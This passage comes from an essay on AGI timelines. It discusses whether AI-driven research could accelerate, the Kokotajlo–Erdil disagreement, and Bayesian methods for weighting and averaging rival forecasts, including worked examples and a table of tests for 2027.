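In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should be shorter than most people think, but he was less surprised by METR's report because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Someone who had ignored the companies' statements has more reason to change their forecast than someone who had already taken them into account. But because so little of the evidence is public, even someone who had ignored the statements should probably move only part of the way to Kokotajlo's date.

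### What could stall the loop

AI companies can copy an AI researcher thousands of times, but this doesn't give them more chips for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, a hundredfold increase in labor with the same chips makes discovery only ten times as fast. Researchers who pick better experiments could loosen this limit because they need fewer of them. The supply of chips is also growing. In Kwa's model, labor and computing power both grow quickly, so changing their relative importance hardly moves the predicted date. This growth does more to support a forecast of 2032 than one of 2027, because companies don't have time to build many more data centers in a year.

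Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for the idea of runaway progress. If a company with a fixed number of chips makes its software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if they take less time to achieve the next doubling than the last one took, and slows down if ideas become harder to find too quickly. In Kwa's equation, with AI supplying all the labor, growth accelerates only when α is larger than β. He put α between about 0.1 and 0.35 and β between 0.3 and 1, so within his ranges progress would nearly always slow down.

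This calculation treats better software only as extra researchers of the same quality. Kwa left out research taste, and he says progress could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. The case for a runaway loop therefore depends heavily on AI becoming a better judge of what to try, and on there being a lot left to find. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill of Baseten asks how far today's methods are from the best learner that anyone could run on a chip. Nobody knows how large that gap is, but if it is small, millions of excellent AI researchers won't find much.

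John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, describes a cycle he has seen several times. A new model comes out, people are amazed and think it is AGI, and after about a month it begins to seem dumb. Its weakest skills, such as judgment and checking its own work, then limit what researchers can do with it. He thinks the cycle might repeat more times than people expect. Like Erdil's argument about undiscovered obstacles, this observation gives no way to estimate how many cycles remain.

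Another objection is that AI can learn some skills only from the real world. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra imagines AI that is extremely good at everything people can turn into a benchmark or training exercise but disappointing elsewhere. He considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already improves models on tasks outside their training. In a comment to Patel, Cindy Wu raised a related problem. Before AI can improve its score on a measure, somebody has to define a measure it can't cheat, and for vague abilities this may be most of the work of building AGI.

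Patel replied that advances made for one purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it later proved good at generating images. He also helped fund a study of why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and learned to generate more of it artificially, which is work that AI could do entirely on a computer.

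His study is good evidence about text for pretraining, but weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular hospital handles an unusual case. AI may need to work in such places, and make mistakes there, to learn it. This would hardly delay a superhuman AI researcher, whose work is nearly all on computers. But AGI could then take several more years, so forecasting such a researcher for 2027 doesn't by itself imply AGI in 2028.

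### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the loop

When Kokotajlo and Erdil met in November, they disagreed mainly about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This is the main reason Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at only around 20%. In Patel's transcript, Erdil's own figure is 10% to 20% over the next three years.

In a software-only singularity, AI would keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, until efficiency had risen by many factors of ten. This might produce ten years' progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to assign such a singularity a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects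 AI's current limitations, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree about when AI will automate research and still give these answers. Suppose each gave a 70% chance that this would happen in time. If Kokotajlo thought a large acceleration was 75% likely to follow and Erdil thought it was 25% likely, their overall estimates would be 53% and 18%. METR's report is mostly evidence about when AI will automate research. Whether a large acceleration follows depends on diminishing returns, and the models' assumptions about those are mainly guesses.

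If the feedback loop works as Kokotajlo expects, Anthropic's pace should keep rising in 2027, to perhaps four or five times the old rate, and other companies should speed up too. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice the old rate. That would still be very fast progress and would bring AGI sooner than the older trends suggest, but it would support Erdil's side of the argument.

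## How to combine the two views into one estimate

Someone who finds both views partly convincing can take a weighted average of the two forecasts to get a single probability of AGI by a given year. They decide how much weight each view deserves and change the weights as results come in. The estimate will be misleading if they count the same evidence several times or use evidence that has little to do with AGI.

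### The procedure

1. Choose one definition of AGI and one deadline. LEAP's definition is a reasonable choice, because it leaves out manual work and limits the cost.
2. Choose a base rate for that deadline, and set the starting weights so that the average of the two forecasts comes out near it.
3. Find a question whose answer we now know, and for which the two views implied different probabilities beforehand. Multiply the odds between the views by the ratio of those probabilities, and repeat for other questions.
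4. Average the two views' current forecasts of AGI, using the new weights.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2036, and the chance of AGI by then is 60% on the scaling view and 10% on the incremental view. A reader who starts with odds of 1 to 2 in favor of the scaling view gives it a weight of one third and the incremental view two thirds, so the combined estimate is 27%. That is between the 12% and 40% that Laplace's rule gives for the next ten years, depending on when we start counting.

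Then AI achieves something that had a 60% chance on the scaling view and a 15% chance on the incremental view. The odds move by a factor of 60/15, or 4:

1/2 × 4 = 2

They are now 2 to 1 in favor of the scaling view, and the new estimate is

2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 10% = 43%

If AI had failed, the factor would have been 40/85, or a little under half, and the estimate would have fallen to 20%. Failures are easy to overlook because people rarely announce that AI still can't do something, so it helps to write the questions down in advance.

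The starting estimate affects the final one about as much as the result does. A reader who starts at 18%, the top of Davidson's range for 2036, ends at 32% after the same success, and one who starts at 40% ends at 53%. Each view's own forecast may also change. A result that surprised supporters of the incremental view should probably lead them to raise their 10%, and the last step should then use the new figure.

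### Why the weights should stay fairly close

Research on combining forecasts gives a reason to keep the weights on the two views fairly close. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, reports that a simple average often beats more sophisticated weighting. The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, and they do this badly when the record is short. The review recommends simple averages when there is little past data and says they also cope better when conditions change, both of which are true of AGI forecasting.

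*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully. In the example, equal weights would give 35% instead of 43%, a smaller difference than the one between the two base rates. Much of this research is about quantities that people forecast repeatedly, such as inflation, so it may not carry over perfectly to AGI. Still, a cautious reader might keep the weights within 3 to 1 in either direction until many unrelated questions have been resolved, which would keep the estimate between about 23% and 48%.

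### Evidence that counts for less than it seems

Suppose AI passes five new benchmarks in a month, and each success had the same 60% chance under the scaling view and 15% under the incremental view. If we treat the five as independent, the odds shift toward the scaling view by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, and the incremental view's weight falls to 0.2%.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI points out that part of this correlation is due to age, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated that the six scores on one public leaderboard of language models contain roughly as much information as two independent scores.

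A better method is to ask how likely each success was once the earlier ones had happened. After the first, the other four might each have had a 90% chance on the scaling view and an 80% chance on the incremental view. The factor for all five is then

(0.6 × 0.9⁴) / (0.15 × 0.8⁴) = 6.4

and the estimate rises from 27% to 48%. The first success alone would have taken it to 43%.

A view that predicts test scores well can still predict AGI badly. People who hold the scaling view expect scores to rise quickly and AGI to follow soon after, and a benchmark result mainly tests the first prediction. Suppose half of the incremental view's starting weight belongs to people who expected scores to rise just as fast but still expect AGI late. They gave the result the same 60% chance as people who hold the scaling view, so it doesn't shift weight from them to the scaling view, and the estimate rises only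 from 27% to 32%.

Forecasters can be hard to sort into these groups. Erdil said on Epoch AI's podcast in 2025 that some of his 2023 predictions, including those about mathematics, had been too conservative. That should make us trust him somewhat less on the speed of progress. It is weaker evidence against his argument that AI has more obstacles ahead than we can see, which matters most for his AGI date.

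Agreement between forecasters can be misleading in the same way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and each gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will too. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right combined forecast is 3/4. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so we can't combine them correctly without knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

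*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) extends this idea to groups. The less the forecasters' information overlaps, the further we should push their average toward 0% or 100%.

AGI forecasters rely on much of the same information. In October 2022, *Deference on AI timelines* surveyed 91 users of two online forums about whose views on timelines they relied on. Apart from themselves, they named Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo was in the next group. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have overstated how much they had thought for themselves. Even so, ten forecasts from a community like this provide far less information than ten independent ones.

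*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that people say where their dates come from. In one of its sample statements, someone reports spending 30 minutes putting their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model and getting a median of 2030. A listener who has already counted Cotra's forecast then knows to give this one little extra weight.

### Leaving room for both views to be wrong

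The two views don't cover every possibility. Current methods might disappoint for years until a new one suddenly brings AGI in 2034. AI's abilities might also stay so uneven that people can't agree whether AGI has arrived. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involves.

A reader could give such possibilities a starting share of 10%, leaving 30% for the scaling view and 60% for the incremental view. Suppose this third group of possibilities gave the result in the example a 30% chance, and gives AGI by 2036 a 20% chance. After the result the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the estimate is

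0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 41%

That hardly differs from 43%, but the 20% is a guess. Varying it from 0% to 100% gives estimates from 39% to 49%.

The third share matters most when something happens that neither view expected. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Comparing only these two groups would favor the experts by a factor of 3.7, nearly as much as in the example, even though they were badly wrong too. Suppose instead that the starting shares are 30% for the experts, 60% for the superforecasters and 10% for a third position that gave gold a 40% chance. After the result, the third position has about half of the weight. When a surprise is this large, we should look for a better theory before deciding which old one did less badly.

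### Averaging probabilities or odds

We wouldn't need to pool forecasts if experts could talk until they agreed, and in theory they can. Neyman describes a 1976 proof by Robert Aumann that two people who start from the same probabilities can't keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge (each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on). Scott Aaronson later showed that they would quickly get close to agreement just by exchanging estimates.

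Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. The two groups probably started from different assumptions or didn't trust each other's reasoning. Sarma and colleagues also find no evidence on whether AI knowledge or forecasting skill should count for more.

So suppose we want to pool Kokotajlo's and Erdil's chances of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and we round them to 50% and 20%. The plain average is 35%. To average the odds instead, we write 50% as 1 to 1 and 20% as 1 to 4, multiply them and take the square root:

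√(1 × 1/4) = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 33%. The two-point difference is trivial, given that both forecasts are rough.

The choice of averaging method matters more when someone is very confident. If one person says 50% and another says 0.1%, the plain average is 25%, while averaging the odds gives 3%. To show why the lower figure can be better, Neyman uses the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each nearly rules out the bed they checked and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. A plain average gives the third bed only a 50% chance, although the monster is almost certainly there. Odds averaging, extended to three outcomes, gives it 95%.

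*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, using a case in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you don't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, and averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be right, 5.5% is correct.

The best method therefore depends on what we are combining. The scaling and incremental views in the example are rival accounts of how AI works, so a weighted average of their probabilities makes sense. Averaging the odds with the same weights would have given 39% instead of 43%. The case for averaging odds is stronger with Kokotajlo and Erdil, because each has already considered the other's arguments. According to Neyman, averaging odds usually does better than plain averaging on real forecasts. *Forecast combinations* still gives one reason to use plain averages, which is that they can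 correct for overconfidence like that of most of Carlini's readers.

### Discounting people with an interest

Nearly everyone who speaks confidently about AGI has something to gain. Company leaders want investment, and investors want the companies they own to look valuable. Critics with books to sell need AI to keep disappointing. Campaigners for a pause benefit if people think AGI is close, while those who want attention on present-day harms benefit if people think it is a distraction.

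As with past hype, how much to discount a prediction depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it even if it were wrong. If a chief executive would predict AGI within a few years with 90% probability when it was near and 80% when it wasn't, the prediction raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.1, so it is very weak evidence. The same goes for the verdict of a critic who calls every new model a letdown. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. LeCun's concession about programming and mathematics is an example, since his company is building an alternative to language models.

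Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so we shouldn't count their spending as independent confirmation. Spending still looks like stronger evidence than talk, because companies lose money if they are wrong. But a company might also spend heavily because it fears what would happen if a rival got to AGI first, even if it doubts that AGI is near.

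People with a stake in a question can mislead us without saying anything false. In an example that Neyman takes from economics, a judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, but not which ones. The prosecutor, who does know and wants as many convictions as possible, picks out the 30 guilty defendants and 29 innocent ones, and truthfully tells the judge that 30 of these 59 are guilty. As far as the judge can tell, each of the 59 is slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent, so a judge who wants to be right as often as possible convicts them all. A company that publishes its best benchmark scores, or a critic who collects a model's silliest mistakes, can mislead us in a similar way. The remedy is to ask for the full set of results, or to rely on tests that an outsider chose beforehand.

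The discount still applies only to claims we take on trust, so it isn't a reason to dismiss arguments from people with a stake in the forecast. For example, whether a model remembers yesterday's corrections doesn't depend on who raised the point.

### Tests for 2027 and after

A prediction is a useful test when the two views differ a lot on it. By that standard, the predictions Erdil gave Patel for 2027 are weaker tests than they look. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, so its arrival would be little evidence against the incremental view. The skeptical forecast *My AI Predictions for 2027* also predicts that AI will beat a wide variety of games it hasn't played before. Erdil's other prediction, that AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, matters for HLMI but hardly at all for a definition of AGI that excludes manual work.

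Some tests are settled before their deadline. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI would succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR's measure of the task length at which AI succeeds half the time had already reached 27 hours by November 2026. A harder test from the same forecast is whether AI can make a complete video game by itself by the end of 2027, at roughly the standard of a mid-budget commercial release. The example prompt is a single sentence asking for a card-based game about a war between humans and robots. This is a good test because the AI would have to make thousands of choices that no computer can check.

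Sarma and colleagues propose that people reconsider long timelines if AI either completes several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Full automation of AI research in 2027, which Kokotajlo expects, would be a stricter test. The probabilities in the table are examples for readers to replace with their own before the results come in.

| Test | Chance on the scaling view | Chance on the incremental view | If it happens, multiply the scaling view's odds by | If it doesn't, multiply by |
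|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027 | 85% | 70% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| METR's 50% time horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) by the end of 2027 | 70% | 35% | 2 | 0.5 |
| AI makes a mid-budget-quality video game from a short prompt by the end of 2027 | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| An AI company fully automates its research by the end of 2027 | 55% | 10% | 5.5 | 0.5 |
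| Anthropic's rate of progress reaches four times its old level by the end of 2027 | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| AI handles everyday online errands as dependably as a competent person by the end of 2029 | 70% | 40% | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In the example, the reader reached odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the scaling view. If a company fully automates its research in 2027, the odds become 11 to 1 and the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 43% to 56%. It should rise further, because the forecasts under both views would also have to rise. If no company does so in 2027, the odds return to even and the estimate falls to 35%. A failure moves the odds less than a success because, even under the scaling view, success is only slightly more likely than not.

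Multiplying all the rows together would count some evidence more than once. A company that had fully automated its research would probably also be improving its models much faster and setting records for time horizons, so those three rows are close to being one test. The Steam, video game and errands rows are somewhat more independent. If AI fails at Steam games, which both views expect it to master, the share set aside for both views being wrong should also increase.

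Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence on whether current methods are enough will come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train, though this test has no set date. Both sides expect such models to do better on existing benchmarks, so higher benchmark scores wouldn't favor either view. A large improvement on kinds of problems that are new to the models should move the weights toward the scaling view, and continued failure on them despite the extra computing power should move the weights toward the incremental view.

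Employment and productivity figures belong in a separate estimate of when AGI will change the economy. If companies are still adopting AI slowly in 2028, that should hardly change an estimate of when AGI will exist.
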